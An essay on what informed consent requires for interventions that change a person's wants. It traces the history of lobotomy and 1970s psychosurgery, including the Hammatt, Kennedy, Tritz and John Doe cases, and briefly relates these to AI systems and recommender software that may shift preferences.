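# Consent Standards for AI Systems That Could Reshape What People Want

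## What consent to a change in one's own wants requires

Informed consent is permission from someone who has the capacity to decide, understands the proposal and chooses freely. This standard works well enough for most of medicine. A patient who wakes from an appendectomy wants roughly what she wanted the day before, and she can say whether the surgeon did what she agreed to. But some interventions change what a person wants. Psychosurgery, which is brain surgery that aims to change mood, thought or behavior, has done this since the 1930s. Electrodes in the brain can also do it, and AI systems may be able to do it through daily conversation alone. All of these interventions complicate consent in the same way, because they can alter the judgment a person would use to accept or reject them.

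The first American lobotomy illustrates this. On September 14, 1936, the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts cut into the frontal lobes of Alice Hammatt, a housewife in her sixties from Topeka, Kansas, who suffered from anxiety, depression and insomnia. Hammatt argued hard against having her head shaved. According to the local-history site Small State Big History, Freeman restrained her while promising to leave her hair alone, then shaved her scalp once she was unconscious. When she woke up, she noticed that her hair was gone but did not care.

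After the operation, Freeman asked Hammatt whether she was happy, and she said yes. She remembered having been upset but could no longer say what about, and told him, "It doesn't seem important now." Elliot Valenstein printed the conversation in his 1986 history of psychosurgery, *Great and Desperate Cures*, and an anonymous reviewer quotes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026). However, *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) reports that she had language difficulties, disorientation and agitation six days after the operation. She lived another five years, which her husband said were the happiest of her life, according to EBSCO's biographical entry *Walter Freeman*.

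The operation removed her distress, and with it her ability to mind the shaved head, the broken promise or whatever else she had lost. The hair is a useful example partly because it is a small matter. Her wishes about it were perfectly clear beforehand, Freeman overrode them, and after the operation she no longer objected.

### The three elements

An American tribunal at Nuremberg, trying German doctors for experiments on prisoners, set out ten principles for human experiments. The first principle of *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", and the judges explained in some detail what they meant by voluntary consent.

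The subject must have legal capacity. In medicine, capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so a person may have it for one choice and lack it for another. *The Nuremberg Code* also requires the subject to know the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment, its methods, its reasonably expected hazards, and its possible effects on their "health or person". The choice must also be voluntary, meaning free from coercion, undue pressure and dependence on the person asking. The Code rules out force, fraud, deceit, duress and overreaching. By that standard, Freeman's promise about the hair would have invalidated any agreement Hammatt gave, even if he had explained everything else well.

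The tribunal was writing about research, but its principles later passed into general codes of medical ethics. American law arrived at much the same test in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), in which the Wayne County Circuit Court barred experimental psychosurgery on involuntarily detained patients. The court required consent to be "competent, knowing and voluntary". It also held that the demands vary with the procedure, so a surgeon removing an appendix needs less certainty about the patient's consent than one proposing something experimental, dangerous and intrusive.

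The Code also gives everyone who initiates, directs or engages in an experiment a personal duty, which they cannot delegate, to check the quality of the consent. It requires that the subject be free to stop. It mentions only the subject's own consent, not that of relatives or guardians.

Consent turns a trespass into a permitted act. The Wayne County Circuit Court described it as the mechanism by which a patient grants a physician the power to act, and treated an operation without informed consent as battery, the civil wrong of touching someone unlawfully. The incision and the outcome may be the same with or without consent, so a good outcome cannot supply the missing permission. This weakens any defense of the Hammatt operation that points to the five happy years. Consent also has limits. The same judges noted that nobody can validly consent to their own murder or maiming.

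Authorization, a broader term than consent, means the act that makes an intervention permissible, whoever performs it. A patient's informed consent is the most familiar kind, but a court order or a statute can also make an intervention permissible, or be presented as doing so.

### Where a change in wants strains them

Philosophers of autonomy usually attach two conditions to it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes them as competency, which covers abilities such as memory, planning and self-control, and authenticity, which requires that a person's motivations and values be truly their own. The standard elements of consent deal mostly with competency. They do not separately test whether the wants behind a decision are the person's own, and consent to an appendectomy hardly needs such a test because the operation does not change those wants.

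The first requirement is knowledge of what the change will do. Valenstein concluded that lobotomy often reduced motivation, drive, insight and foresight. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon, quotes the view that every patient probably loses "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality". Even if Hammatt had heard and understood all of this beforehand, she would have judged the loss of foresight by the concerns she had at the time, and the same loss might not have mattered to her after the operation. A doctor can truthfully tell such a patient that she will not mind. Whether that is good news depends on whether she would lose a groundless fear or her concern for her children.

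People often agree to things without being able to know how their outlook will change. They have children, emigrate or join religious orders, and few people think those choices are void, so incomplete knowledge of one's future wants can't be enough to defeat consent. But those changes mostly come slowly, and the person can object, bargain or back out along the way. A treatment that works faster, or that changes the person's inclination to object, takes away that protection.

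The freedom to stop offers less protection when a treatment can change whether the subject wants to stop. The ninth principle of the Code lets subjects end an experiment when continuing "seems" impossible to them, so it relies on their own judgment, and a person whom the treatment has made placid may never reach that point. The problem doesn't arise with a lobotomy, which can't be stopped once the surgeon has cut, but it does with anything that continues, such as a drug, a stimulator or a daily conversation. Stopping may be physically easy in such cases while the wish to stop fades. Under the tenth principle, the scientist in charge must also stop the experiment if it is likely to cause injury, disability or death, but a loss of interest in one's work would not obviously qualify.

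Consent can be less than fully voluntary even before treatment starts, because the people with the most reason to want a change in themselves are often desperate and may have only one person offering them relief. *Looking Back*, by the historian Raz (2014), opens with a letter to Freeman from Wilma Rogers, a 24-year-old patient. Freeman had lobotomized her twice in 1954, the second time at her request, and she was asking for a third operation. She compared herself to a prisoner whose bars were made of anxiety. Nobody was forcing her, and Raz insists on taking her active part in seeking treatment seriously. But she had already had two lobotomies when she asked for the third. If an intervention increases the desire for more of itself, as addictive drugs do, each later consent counts for less than the one before. Nothing in her letter suggests that surgery did this to Rogers, whose anxiety seems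 simply to have persisted after it.

Satisfaction afterwards is much weaker evidence than it seems. Raz also quotes a father whose son had come out of the operation with a seizure disorder, had fallen on a heating pipe during a fit, and was living in an institution with severe burns. The father wrote that the young man had "no emotional reaction whatsoever" and so was spared mental torment. Both parents were thankful. But a patient who no longer reacts will not complain whether the operation helped him or ruined him, so the absence of complaints is little evidence that it helped.

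A patient's report of contentment after a lobotomy is evidence of a real difference, because the operation did not guarantee contentment. Rogers stayed miserable through two lobotomies and said so. Better evidence would be something the operation could not have produced, such as what the patient wanted for herself beforehand. A smoker who wants not to want cigarettes has a higher-order preference, a preference about her own preferences. If a treatment ends the craving, she gets what she asked for, which is about as clear a case of consent to a changed want as one could find. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that any ethics of preference change needs such preferences, and that people also have preferences about method. The smoker might be glad to lose the craving through willpower or a patch, but furious to learn that her husband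 had been secretly putting something in her tea.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's approval of a change in her own wants should count most before the change, after it, or only if she gives it both times.

### Beliefs, moods and motivations

Some influences pose far fewer problems for consent than others, partly because they change different things. Franklin and colleagues distinguish mental states that describe the world from states that aim to bring something about in it. Beliefs are the first kind. Someone who learns that the bakery shuts at two will go earlier, but she wants bread as much as she did before.

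Motivation is what moves a person to act. It consists of desires and goals, which aim at bringing something about, and the drive to pursue them. A woman who takes up running to lose weight, and a year later runs because she can't bear a day without it, has undergone a preference change. What she wants has changed, whether or not her beliefs about running have.

Changes in wants caused by mood are harder to classify. After a bad night's sleep, a person's job and friends can seem hardly worth the effort, even though nothing about them has changed. After a decent night, the person wants them again.

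The distinction between beliefs and wants matters for consent because experience can correct false beliefs in a way that it can't correct wants. A customer who thinks the bakery is open changes her mind when she finds the door locked. Someone who has been misled about the facts can find out in a similar way, but it is much less clear what would alert someone whose goals others have altered.

Beliefs, moods and wants overlap in practice. Franklin and colleagues draw on a model of behavior that places attitudes and beliefs within "reflective" motivation and emotional reactions within "automatic" motivation. Their own definition of a preference covers any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. That seems too broad for a consent rule, since cheering up a friend would then need her permission. But Franklin and colleagues also stress that behavior and preferences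 shape each other, so moods matter more than their passing nature suggests. Someone kept listless for six months will stop doing things she used to enjoy, and may well stop wanting to.

### Informing, persuading, manipulating and acting on the brain

How a person's wants are changed matters as well as what they become. A pharmacist informs a patient by mentioning that a pill causes drowsiness. A friend who argues for taking a job in another city, and listens to the answer, is persuading. She wants a particular outcome, but she gives reasons that the other person can examine and reject.

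Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it. An example is a hotel website with a countdown clock that restarts on every visit. Definitions vary, and they cover different cases. Franklin and colleagues cite one test under which influence is manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice, and another account under which hidden influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the preferences they have. Suppose a parent knows exactly why a shop puts sweets beside the till, but buys them anyway to calm a screaming child. This raises no problem under the second account, but quite possibly does under the first.

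Acting directly on the brain can change what people want without giving them reasons. Morning coffee, for example, makes a person readier to start work without any argument for starting. Read strictly, the reflective-choice test would make coffee and every psychiatric drug manipulative. Coffee is acceptable because the drinker chose it beforehand, knows roughly what it does, and will be free of it by evening. Someone being persuaded can keep reflecting for as long as the conversation lasts, but a surgery patient has to do nearly all of their reflecting by the time they consent. Consent to surgery therefore has to meet a much higher standard than anything friends require of each other before an argument.

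Software that selects what people see does not fit neatly anywhere on this scale. Each item it shows may be accurate, which looks like informing, but the selection serves a purpose. Franklin and colleagues point out that companies design commercial recommender systems to serve the platform's interest and aim them at behavior, such as clicking, buying or staying longer. Because behavior and preferences influence each other, these systems can change users' tastes over time. Not every such change is wrongful. A rule requiring consent for all preference change would outlaw schools, novels and most friendships, so the same paper distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

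### Who might authorize a change

If the person's own consent is in doubt, somebody else may claim the power to authorize the change, or to forbid it. In the Michigan case the patient, his parents, two review committees and a court all passed judgment on a single proposed operation. The candidates are these:

- The person whose wants would change, who may agree in advance, during the intervention, or both.
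- A relative or guardian, who gives surrogate consent, meaning permission on behalf of someone else. Parents do this for small children whenever they take them to a doctor.
- A clinician or institution, acting on professional judgment, as when an emergency team treats an unconscious patient.
- An independent panel. Independent review is approval by people who neither provide the intervention nor gain from it.
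- A court, which can permit or forbid an intervention for a particular person after hearing evidence.
- A legislature, which can allow, restrict or ban a whole class of interventions for everybody at once.
- A company, which decides what its product does to the people who use it, and usually points to the terms they accepted when they signed up.

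## Lobotomy and the people who authorized it, 1935 to 1960

The procedure was ten months old when Freeman and Watts operated on Alice Hammatt. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz had introduced it in Lisbon on November 12, 1935. He had no training in neurosurgery and gout had damaged his hands, so the surgeon Pedro Almeida Lima operated. Moniz called the procedure leucotomy, meaning a cut in the white matter, the fibers that connect parts of the brain.

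At first, Lima opened the side of the skull and injected alcohol to kill fibers beneath the prefrontal cortex, the foremost part of the brain. How far the alcohol spread was hard to judge, and some patients needed several injections. From the ninth patient on, he used a leucotome, a hollow rod with a retractable wire loop. He pushed the rod into the brain, released the loop and turned it to cut loose a core of tissue about a centimeter across. He usually cut six cores on each side, without being able to see them.

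Moniz believed that the cells of a disturbed brain were healthy but the connections among them had become fixed, which kept the patient's mind on the same few ideas. He thought better connections could form if a surgeon destroyed the fixed ones. In *On deciding to have a lobotomy*, the philosopher Cooper (2014) points out that Moniz reported recoveries within a week, which is very quick for connections to regrow, and suspects that the theory was an afterthought.

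Moniz had operated on twenty patients by February 1936 and published his results in March. Twelve of the patients were women, most had depression or schizophrenia, and they had been ill for between four weeks and 22 years. He reported that seven had recovered, seven had improved and six were unchanged, with no deaths and nobody worse. He judged these results himself, between one and ten weeks after surgery. He declared the first patient cured, although she never left the mental hospital. All twenty had complications, including apathy, lethargy and disorientation. Moniz called these temporary, but ten weeks after surgery was too soon to know that.

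The patients had come from a Lisbon mental hospital whose medical director, José de Matos Sobral Cid, took them back after surgery. At a meeting in Paris that July, Cid described them as "diminished" and attributed the changes to shock and brain injury. He knew the patients before and after the operation and, unlike Moniz, was not promoting it, so his opinion deserves more weight than Moniz's percentages.

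### Doing without the surgeon

Freeman and Watts at first cut cores of brain tissue as Moniz had, then developed their own method in 1937. Watts drilled a hole in each side of the skull, inserted a blunt, narrow knife and swung it to cut the fibers between the frontal lobes and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses. Freeman told him where to aim. Neither man could see what the knife was cutting, according to *An obsession, a hobby or an expiation?* (Allen, 2019), an account by a woman whose mother Freeman later lobotomized. By 1942 the pair had operated on about 200 people and rated 63 percent of them improved, 23 percent unchanged and 14 percent worse.

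This operation needed a neurosurgeon and an operating room, and many state mental hospitals had neither. Freeman found a solution in the work of Amarro Fiamberti, an Italian psychiatrist who had been reaching the frontal lobes through the eye sockets since 1937. Freeman practiced on cadavers with an ice pick from his kitchen. In what he called the transorbital lobotomy, he knocked the patient out with electroshock, slid a pick under the upper eyelid, hammered it through the thin bone above the eye and swung it to cut the fibers behind. He then did the same on the other side. The procedure took about ten minutes.

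Freeman operated on his first transorbital patient, a housewife named Ellen Ionesco, in his Washington office on January 17, 1946, according to a radio story carried by KANW (2005). He did the first ten operations there and expected the patients to go home with relatives or by taxi, according to MDedge. He boasted that he could teach "any damned fool, even a psychiatrist" to do the procedure in about 20 minutes (Literary Hub, *A Brief and Awful History*). Watts objected to the method, the lack of sterile technique and operating in an office, and their partnership broke up.

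The change affected authorization as well as safety. An operation in a hospital needs the cooperation of a surgeon, an anesthetist and an administrator, and any of them can refuse. According to MDedge, Freeman was probably right that no local hospital would have let him operate alone. Once he could operate without a hospital, he no longer needed their agreement, and the only remaining check was whoever made decisions for the patient. He also stopped treating lobotomy as a last resort and, Allen writes, came to favor it at the first signs of mental illness.

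American surgeons performed 684 lobotomies between 1940 and 1944, then 5,074 in 1949, the year Moniz shared the Nobel Prize. By 1951 the total had passed 18,600, and it eventually reached about 40,000. (Small State Big History's figure of as many as 51,000 by 1951 doesn't fit these counts.) Nearly 60 percent of the American patients were women. In England and Wales, *Family influence and psychiatric care* puts the number at over 10,000 between 1942 and 1954. One estimate for Denmark, Norway and Sweden is 9,300 lobotomies, about two and a half times as many per person as in the United States.

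### Why concern went with distress

Freeman thought that the thalamus supplied thoughts with emotion, and that cutting its links to the frontal lobes would leave a psychosis in place but remove what he called its "emotional sting". Something like this often happened. Patients who had heard voices went on hearing them but stopped minding, and patients in chronic pain still felt the pain but no longer seemed troubled by it.

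The distress a thought causes is also much of what makes a person act on it. A tenant pays the rent partly because he dreads eviction. Worrying about next month and planning for it both depend on picturing next month and caring how it goes. The prefrontal cortex is heavily involved in planning, decisions and social behavior. Nobody had identified separate fibers for needless dread and useful concern, and even if they existed, a surgeon cutting blind with a blunt knife could not have severed one set and spared the other. Staudt, Herring and colleagues (2019) write in *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* that the larger American cuts presumably disrupted widespread networks that process emotion.

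A chimpanzee in John Fulton's physiology laboratory at Yale flew into a rage whenever she failed at a puzzle. After surgeons removed her frontal lobes, she made more mistakes and no longer got upset about them. Early lobotomists cited this experiment in favor of operating. It could also have served as a warning, since the same operation that reduced her ability stopped her from caring about the loss.

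Doctors came to call the effects in humans the post-leucotomy syndrome, a mixture of apathy, blunted emotion and loss of inhibition. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* adds abulia (a lack of will or initiative) and trouble with planning, and reports that these effects tended to undermine patients' capacity to make decisions. Severity varied widely. Freeman described his moderate successes as "slightly flattened emotionally, a little slow, a little careless", and one 29-year-old woman as a satisfactory patient "with the personality of an oyster". In the studies that Cooper reviews, about 3 percent of patients died and about 6 percent had seizures.

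### Who said yes

Doctors usually chose which patients to propose for lobotomy, and permission usually came from the patients' relatives. In Devon in 1943 the medical superintendent wrote that he was choosing chronic patients who were "very difficult to nurse", and that he would have the operation done "if the consent of the relatives is given". He also ran the wards, and he listed relief for the nursing staff among the benefits. He thought it fair to ask the families to help pay.

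The relatives knew very little. In an earlier treatment, doctors infected patients with malaria to cause a fever. The Devon consent form called this the "latest method of treatment" and left out the risks. Voluntary patients could refuse it but were not eligible to consent to it, so their relatives signed. Some families wrote in to request lobotomies, and more did so after the radio reported Moniz's Nobel Prize. The superintendent sometimes refused, and a few families then moved the patient to a hospital that would operate.

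In the United States, the Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former servicemen, used much the same arrangement. PBS NewsHour's *The 'forgotten' lobotomies on World War II vets* (2013) puts the number of documented operations at 1,930, a figure from a Wall Street Journal investigation. Michael Phillips, the Journal's reporter, said in MPR News' *The VA's sad record of lobotomies* (2014) that doctors recommended surgery knowing they were gambling with a man's personality, and that families took their advice.

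One of these men was Roman Tritz, who had flown 34 combat missions in a bomber and then developed delusions at home. His sisters were afraid of him. His parents agreed to a lobotomy on the doctors' recommendation, and on July 1, 1953, orderlies held him down for the operation. It did not stop his delusions. Sixty years later, at the age of 90, he told a reporter, "I never did want that lobotomy," in a story distributed by the Associated Press (2014). He added that it had been his duty to take it.

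Tritz is a useful comparison for Hammatt, who had objected to having her head shaved but supposedly no longer minded when she woke up. Hammatt's husband, Theodore, sought the operation after hearing about Freeman's new procedure. The story about her hair comes from Small State Big History, a late, secondhand source, and presumably goes back to Freeman, who was there before and after and had good reason to like it. It may well be true, but anybody just out of an anesthetic with fresh brain wounds might be indifferent to a haircut. Six days later she was agitated again, so the story is decent evidence only that she stopped caring for a short while. Theodore is also the main witness to her five happy years.

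Rosemary Kennedy was 23 when her father, Joseph, arranged for Freeman and Watts to operate on her in 1941. Accounts of her condition differ. Porfyri and Tarantili list mild developmental delays, anxiety and epilepsy, while Watts thought she was mentally ill and not intellectually disabled. Small State Big History adds that she had become argumentative and was slipping out to meet men, which threatened to embarrass a prominent family. Watts recalled that she was probably awake under a mild tranquilizer. He had her count and sing while he cut, and used her responses to decide how far to go. She needed constant care for the rest of her life, and her parents reportedly came to regret the operation deeply. Her father may have sincerely wanted to help her, but he also had a family reputation to protect, and the operation did not require approval from anyone without such an interest.

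Howard Dully was 12 when Freeman gave him a transorbital lobotomy in 1960. Allen writes that his father and stepmother authorized it, and that the stepmother "apparently wanted him out of her hair". That account of her motive is secondhand, and Allen has her own reasons to think badly of Freeman. But it is undisputed that the ordinary consent parents give for a child's surgery was enough for an irreversible operation on his frontal lobes. Allen complains that Freeman did not probe the relatives' reasons for coming to him, either in Dully's case or in her own family's.

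Her mother, Gretchen Reb, did consent. Freeman met her on a Friday in July 1950, diagnosed schizophrenia at once and operated the following Monday. Shortly before, Reb's husband had told her that he was staying only for the children's sake, and Allen believes she agreed in the hope of winning him back. Although he was a journalist and his sister was a reference librarian, he did not research the operation, and he assured his parents that his wife was "apt to remain generally the same". Freeman was then claiming in print that transorbital patients recovered without any apparent personality deficit. Reb therefore consented under pressure from the person she most depended on, and neither of them understood what the operation would do.

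A few patients asked for surgery themselves, as Wilma Rogers did. In the early 1950s a 24-year-old woman in a state mental hospital, with a long record of arrests for brawling, approached two doctors working in Rhode Island. She badly wanted to change her conduct but could not, and psychiatric treatment had failed. José Delgado, one of the doctors, recorded that she and her mother asked for electrodes in her brain or, failing that, a lobotomy. Her case is about as close as this period comes to that of the smoker who wants not to want cigarettes, although after several years spent mostly in jails and mental institutions she may have felt she had little to lose.

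Relatives could also refuse, and hospitals seem to have respected their decision. In an early controlled trial in 1951, Friedman and colleagues used a comparison group of 100 patients whom the staff had selected for lobotomy but whose relatives had refused. Hospital doctors sometimes refused too. Freeman wanted to operate on Reb a second time, but Max Witte, the superintendent of the Iowa institution where she was by then a patient, did not allow it. She left the hospital for good in October 1952.

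### The letters to Freeman

Freeman kept in touch with his patients for decades, and many of them and their families wrote to thank him. Raz read this correspondence to find out why people had welcomed an operation that now looks monstrous. She concludes that Freeman, his patients and their relatives agreed about what counted as success. They wanted an end to visible suffering and a return to useful work, and they often got some of both.

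Freeman drew up a "life-chart" for each patient that tracked paid work and housework. Patients and relatives used the same measure in their letters. One patient reported that she did her own housework except on Fridays, when a cleaner came. A daughter wrote approvingly that her mother had "developed into a pretty reliable dishwasher". Families asked Freeman for advice about marriages and in-laws, and one patient's sister sent him retirement paperwork to fill in because her brother had no other doctor. When a patient died after a second operation, her sister thanked Freeman and Watts for their concern and said she was sure the patient would have thanked them too.

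It would be arrogant to dismiss all this gratitude as delusion, because the writers knew what life had been like before surgery and few later critics did. But Freeman would have received many grateful letters whether or not the operation was a good idea. He sent patients Christmas cards, and the people who kept writing to him for years were mostly those who liked him. He also recruited patients as advocates, asking an early one, Katherine Garver, whether she had convinced the "doubting Thomases" who had advised her against surgery. Relatives had often made the decision themselves, so it would have been painful for them to conclude that they had been wrong.

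Many of the letters come from relatives. Freeman had not operated on them, so their judgment was intact, but they could observe only the patient's outward behavior. A daughter can see that her mother has stopped weeping and washes the dishes, but she can't easily tell whether her mother still looks forward to anything.

Patients could report on their lives after a lobotomy, but the operation may have changed the standard they used to judge them. A woman who once wanted to run a business might describe a day of chores accurately and call it a good life because she no longer wants the business. Her description would be more reliable than her judgment. One British patient told the psychiatrist Maurice Partridge, "In my heart I've no pity or feeling, and I used to have." She could compare herself with what she had been, and her statement is informative whether or not the loss bothered her. Better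 follow-up could have collected more statements like hers, but it would not have settled whether a patient's judgment from before or after the operation should count.

In the worst cases, the patient can't meaningfully be asked afterward whether the lobotomy was a mistake. Cooper observes that a patient deciding about lobotomy can't sensibly weigh the regret she might feel if it goes badly, because a very bad result would leave her incapable of regret. Other people can regret it, as Rosemary Kennedy's parents did.

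Reb's case shows another way the record could mislead. Freeman visited her in 1959, photographed her looking happy, and counted her among his successes. Allen credits Witte and his staff, because within six months of the operation her mother had become so psychotic that she needed to be committed, and she improved in their care. Rogers killed herself in 1956, and Freeman wrote that it was "regrettable" that his treatment had not prevented it.

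### The case for operating

Defenders of lobotomy begin with the conditions in mental hospitals at the time. In 1946 Albert Maisel reported in *Life* magazine that many American mental hospitals were little better than concentration camps, and his article included photographs of naked patients in bare rooms. Few long-stay patients ever left. A study of Ontario hospitals found that a patient who had been there for four and a half years had a 95 percent chance of still being there five years later. Doctors could also use electroshock, insulin comas and high-pressure hoses, but Phillips found veterans who had shown little improvement after more than 100 insulin comas.

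Some patients' lives improved after lobotomy. Rose Thorner had spent ten years on a locked ward, where she asked to be allowed to die, smeared feces and attacked people. After her lobotomy in 1947, she moved to a lodging house, had a busy social life and volunteered at a hospital. Ellen Ionesco's daughter said her mother had been violently suicidal before the operation and that afterwards "it was just peace".

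The 1951 trial seemed to show that such cases were more than luck. Friedman's team followed 254 lobotomized patients and the 100 whose relatives had refused the operation. After two years, 38 percent of the lobotomized patients were living at home, compared with 2 percent of the others. About 7 percent of the lobotomized patients were on wards for disturbed patients, compared with 60 percent of the others.

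Cooper uses figures like these to work out what a rational patient should have chosen. The method is to maximize expected utility: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the higher total. She gives 100 points to leaving the hospital through natural recovery, and 60 to leaving after a lobotomy, because of the damage to personality. Staying in the hospital and dying both get zero. With a 33 percent chance of leaving after surgery and a 5 percent chance without it, the totals are:

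- Lobotomy: 0.33 × 60, or about 20 points
- No lobotomy: 0.05 × 100, or 5 points

By this method, surgery is the better choice as long as a recovery after lobotomy is worth more than about 15 percent of a natural one. Cooper leaves open whether the lobotomists were right or it is a mistake to use the method for such a decision.

The 33 percent is the weakest input. Starting in the late 1950s, controlled studies with longer follow-up found much worse results. Barahal followed 1,000 patients for five to ten years and still found 16 percent well enough to leave the hospital, compared with 2 percent of a comparison group. But Robin matched 198 patients with 198 controls and found no benefit, and in 1964 McKenzie and Kaczanowski found no significant difference in discharge rates. If 5 percent go home either way, lobotomy scores 3 points on Cooper's scale and doing nothing scores 5. Most of Robin's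 patients had been in the hospital for under two years, when natural recovery is most common, so his study is a poor guide to outcomes for long-term patients. McKenzie and Kaczanowski's result is harder to dismiss because most of their patients had been ill for many years.

They suspected that consent had skewed the 1951 comparison, because families who agreed to surgery might have differed from families who refused in ways that affected recovery. Cooper finds it odd to think that the consenting families were the more supportive ones. The suspicion seems more reasonable if the measure is living at home. A patient can go home only if somebody will take her in, and a family that consents to brain surgery may be trying to get her back.

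Even on the old numbers, the defense covers fewer people than it first appears to. It applies to severely ill patients who had spent years in an institution, and Cooper says that many operations fell outside it. Hammatt, Kennedy, Dully and Reb were not long-stay patients on a back ward. The calculation also concerns an idealized patient who knows the evidence and reasons well. Tritz, after eight years of failed treatment, was closer to the kind of patient the defense covers, but he didn't want the operation. A favorable calculation might have been a good argument to put to him, but it gave his parents no special right to decide for him.

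### Why it ended

Lobotomy had opponents from the start, most of whom thought it damaged people or did not work. Paul Courbon, a Parisian psychiatrist, argued in 1936 that mutilating an organ could not improve its function. In 1947 the Swedish psychiatrist Snorre Wohlfahrt called the methods crude and hazardous. The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to the question of authorization in 1948. He suggested that lobotomy was popular because it made patients easier to look after, and remarked that "killing them makes their custodial care still easier".

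Soviet reviewers had been skeptical since the 1930s, citing a reported death rate of 5 percent and the fact that fear and depression often lift without surgery. The Soviet Union banned the operation in December 1950 as "contrary to the principles of humanity", at the urging of the psychiatrist Vasily Gilyarovsky. Gilyarovsky also disliked the theory behind it, which he considered typically American. A ban takes the decision away from everyone, including desperate patients and exhausted mothers. It would have protected Tritz but left Rose Thorner on her locked ward.

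In the United States, chlorpromazine, sold as Thorazine, became available in 1954, the year after Tritz's operation, and made lobotomy nearly obsolete. It calmed severe psychosis, and unlike a lobotomy, a doctor could stop it. An early report on the drug described a patient who improved greatly. The patient's family had earlier turned down a lobotomy because they "had more faith than we did". The drug can't fully explain lobotomy's decline, since American operations had peaked in 1949, but it gave hospitals an alternative that critics had not been able to offer.

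Consent played a small part in turning opinion against lobotomy. The leading objections at the time were about harm, evidence and theory. Staudt and colleagues do include operations on institutionalized patients without informed consent among the things that changed opinion, and *The Legacy of Egas Moniz* also lists consent among the criticisms. Jack El-Hai, Freeman's biographer, told The GW Hatchet that one lesson of lobotomy is to use experimental procedures only with proper consent. Lobotomy peaked in the United States two years after the Nuremberg Code, but the Code covered experiments, and doctors regarded lobotomy as treatment. American courts and legislatures did not seriously limit what relatives could authorize until the 1970s.

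Largactil, the drug that replaced lobotomy, was introduced under the same arrangements as the operation. From 1954 the Devon hospitals tried it on almost every patient, regardless of diagnosis. Patients who were "quiet and co-operative" did not have to take it, but staff gave it to the noisy ones, sometimes at three or four times the recommended dose.

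## Courts, legislatures and a national commission, 1970 to 1978

American surgeons had largely given up lobotomy by the 1960s, but some kept operating on the brain for psychiatric reasons, with better tools. Using X-rays and three-dimensional coordinates, they could guide a thin electrode to a chosen spot deep in the brain, stimulate the tissue there with a weak current to see what happened, and burn it away with a stronger one. Mearns (1975), in *Law and the Physical Control of the Mind*, credits these techniques and new knowledge about what particular parts of the brain do for a revival of psychosurgery.

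Three Boston doctors, the neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin, thought the new methods might help with violence. In September 1967, after a summer of riots in American cities, they wrote to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They noted that most people in slums had not rioted, and asked whether there was "something peculiar about the violent slum dweller". They suspected brain dysfunction, and wanted doctors to find and treat people with "low violence thresholds" before those people did more harm. Mark and Ervin argued the case at length in their 1970 book, *Violence and the Brain*.

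One of the patients in the book was Julia, a 21-year-old with epilepsy who had seriously assaulted about a dozen people and stabbed a nurse with scissors. She had encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, before she was two. Drugs, psychotherapy and electroshock had not helped her. Her doctors destroyed tissue in her left temporal lobe, but her symptoms persisted. They then attached a radio device to electrodes on the right side so they could stimulate her brain from over 100 feet away while she moved around her room.

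Julia was at least a plausible candidate for brain surgery, since she had a diseased brain and had tried nearly everything else. But her case was very different from that of a man who throws a brick in a riot, and the three doctors had no good evidence connecting the two.

Peter Breggin, a psychiatrist in Washington, began a public campaign against the doctors in 1972. In *Psychosurgery for Political Purposes* (1975), he accuses them of redefining a political problem as a disease and then using public fear to raise money. By his account, Congress directed the National Institute of Mental Health to award them $500,000, and when Massachusetts General Hospital turned the money down, it went to the doctors' own private foundation, which also took over responsibility for protecting their patients. Breggin adds that Julia and another patient, Thomas R., could never function in society again after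 surgery. Ervin protested that many people had misinterpreted the 1967 letter.

Breggin wrote as a campaigner and called his opponents' outlook totalitarian, so his accounts of their patients need more support than he gives them. His claim that violence as such is not a disease was stronger. Donald Tower, acting director of the federal neurology institute, told a newsletter that Breggin was "really right" about this.

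Other critics feared that the government would use surgery to subdue Black people and dissidents. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), the report of a commission Congress created in 1974, describes how this fear spread through *Ebony* magazine, the film *A Clockwork Orange* and the news that surgeons had operated on three California prisoners. Ervin replied that anyone who wanted to manipulate large groups would use drugs. The psychiatrist Willard Gaylin told a Senate committee that a would-be dictator would find television, schools and drugs cheaper and more convenient than electrodes. These are good answers to the fear of mass control, but they don't address the danger to a man in a locked hospital whose doctors want to perform a particular operation on him.

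### John Doe's signature

In 1972 Ernst Rodin, a neurologist at the Lafayette Clinic in Detroit, and Jacques Gottlieb, its director, proposed a study of "uncontrollable aggression". The subjects would be 24 men whom Michigan was holding as criminal sexual psychopaths. Some would take cyproterone acetate, a drug that blocks male hormones. Surgeons would operate on the others' amygdalas, brain structures involved in fear and anger. The state legislature funded the study.

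That August, Rodin reported on a visit to Mark in Boston. When Rodin explained that his patients would not have epilepsy, Mark told him he had "no ethical right" to operate on them. Rodin replied that Mark's own book had misled him. He went ahead, although the state's whole mental health system yielded only one patient suitable for surgery.

The court called this patient John Doe, though the public later learned his name was Louis Smith. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering a student nurse at a hospital where he was a patient and then raping her body. In January 1955, when he was 18, a judge committed him without a trial under a law that Michigan repealed in 1968. He had been in Ionia State Hospital for over 17 years when he signed the consent form on October 27, 1972.

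In the consent form, Doe stated that years of treatment had not enabled him to control his "outbursts of rage", but Slovenko reports in *Psychosurgery* that he had shown no violent outbursts during his confinement. According to the form, doctors would put fine wires into his brain and pass weak currents through them. This might make him want to commit a violent or sexual act, so they would try to have enough people present to control him. If they found an abnormal area, they would destroy it or cut it out. The listed risks would also have applied to an operation for a tumor: infection, bleeding, paralysis, loss of sensation, difficulties with speech and thinking, and death. The form included no warning that his emotions might become blunted or that he might lose interest in things, even though he was agreeing to let surgeons change what moved him to act.

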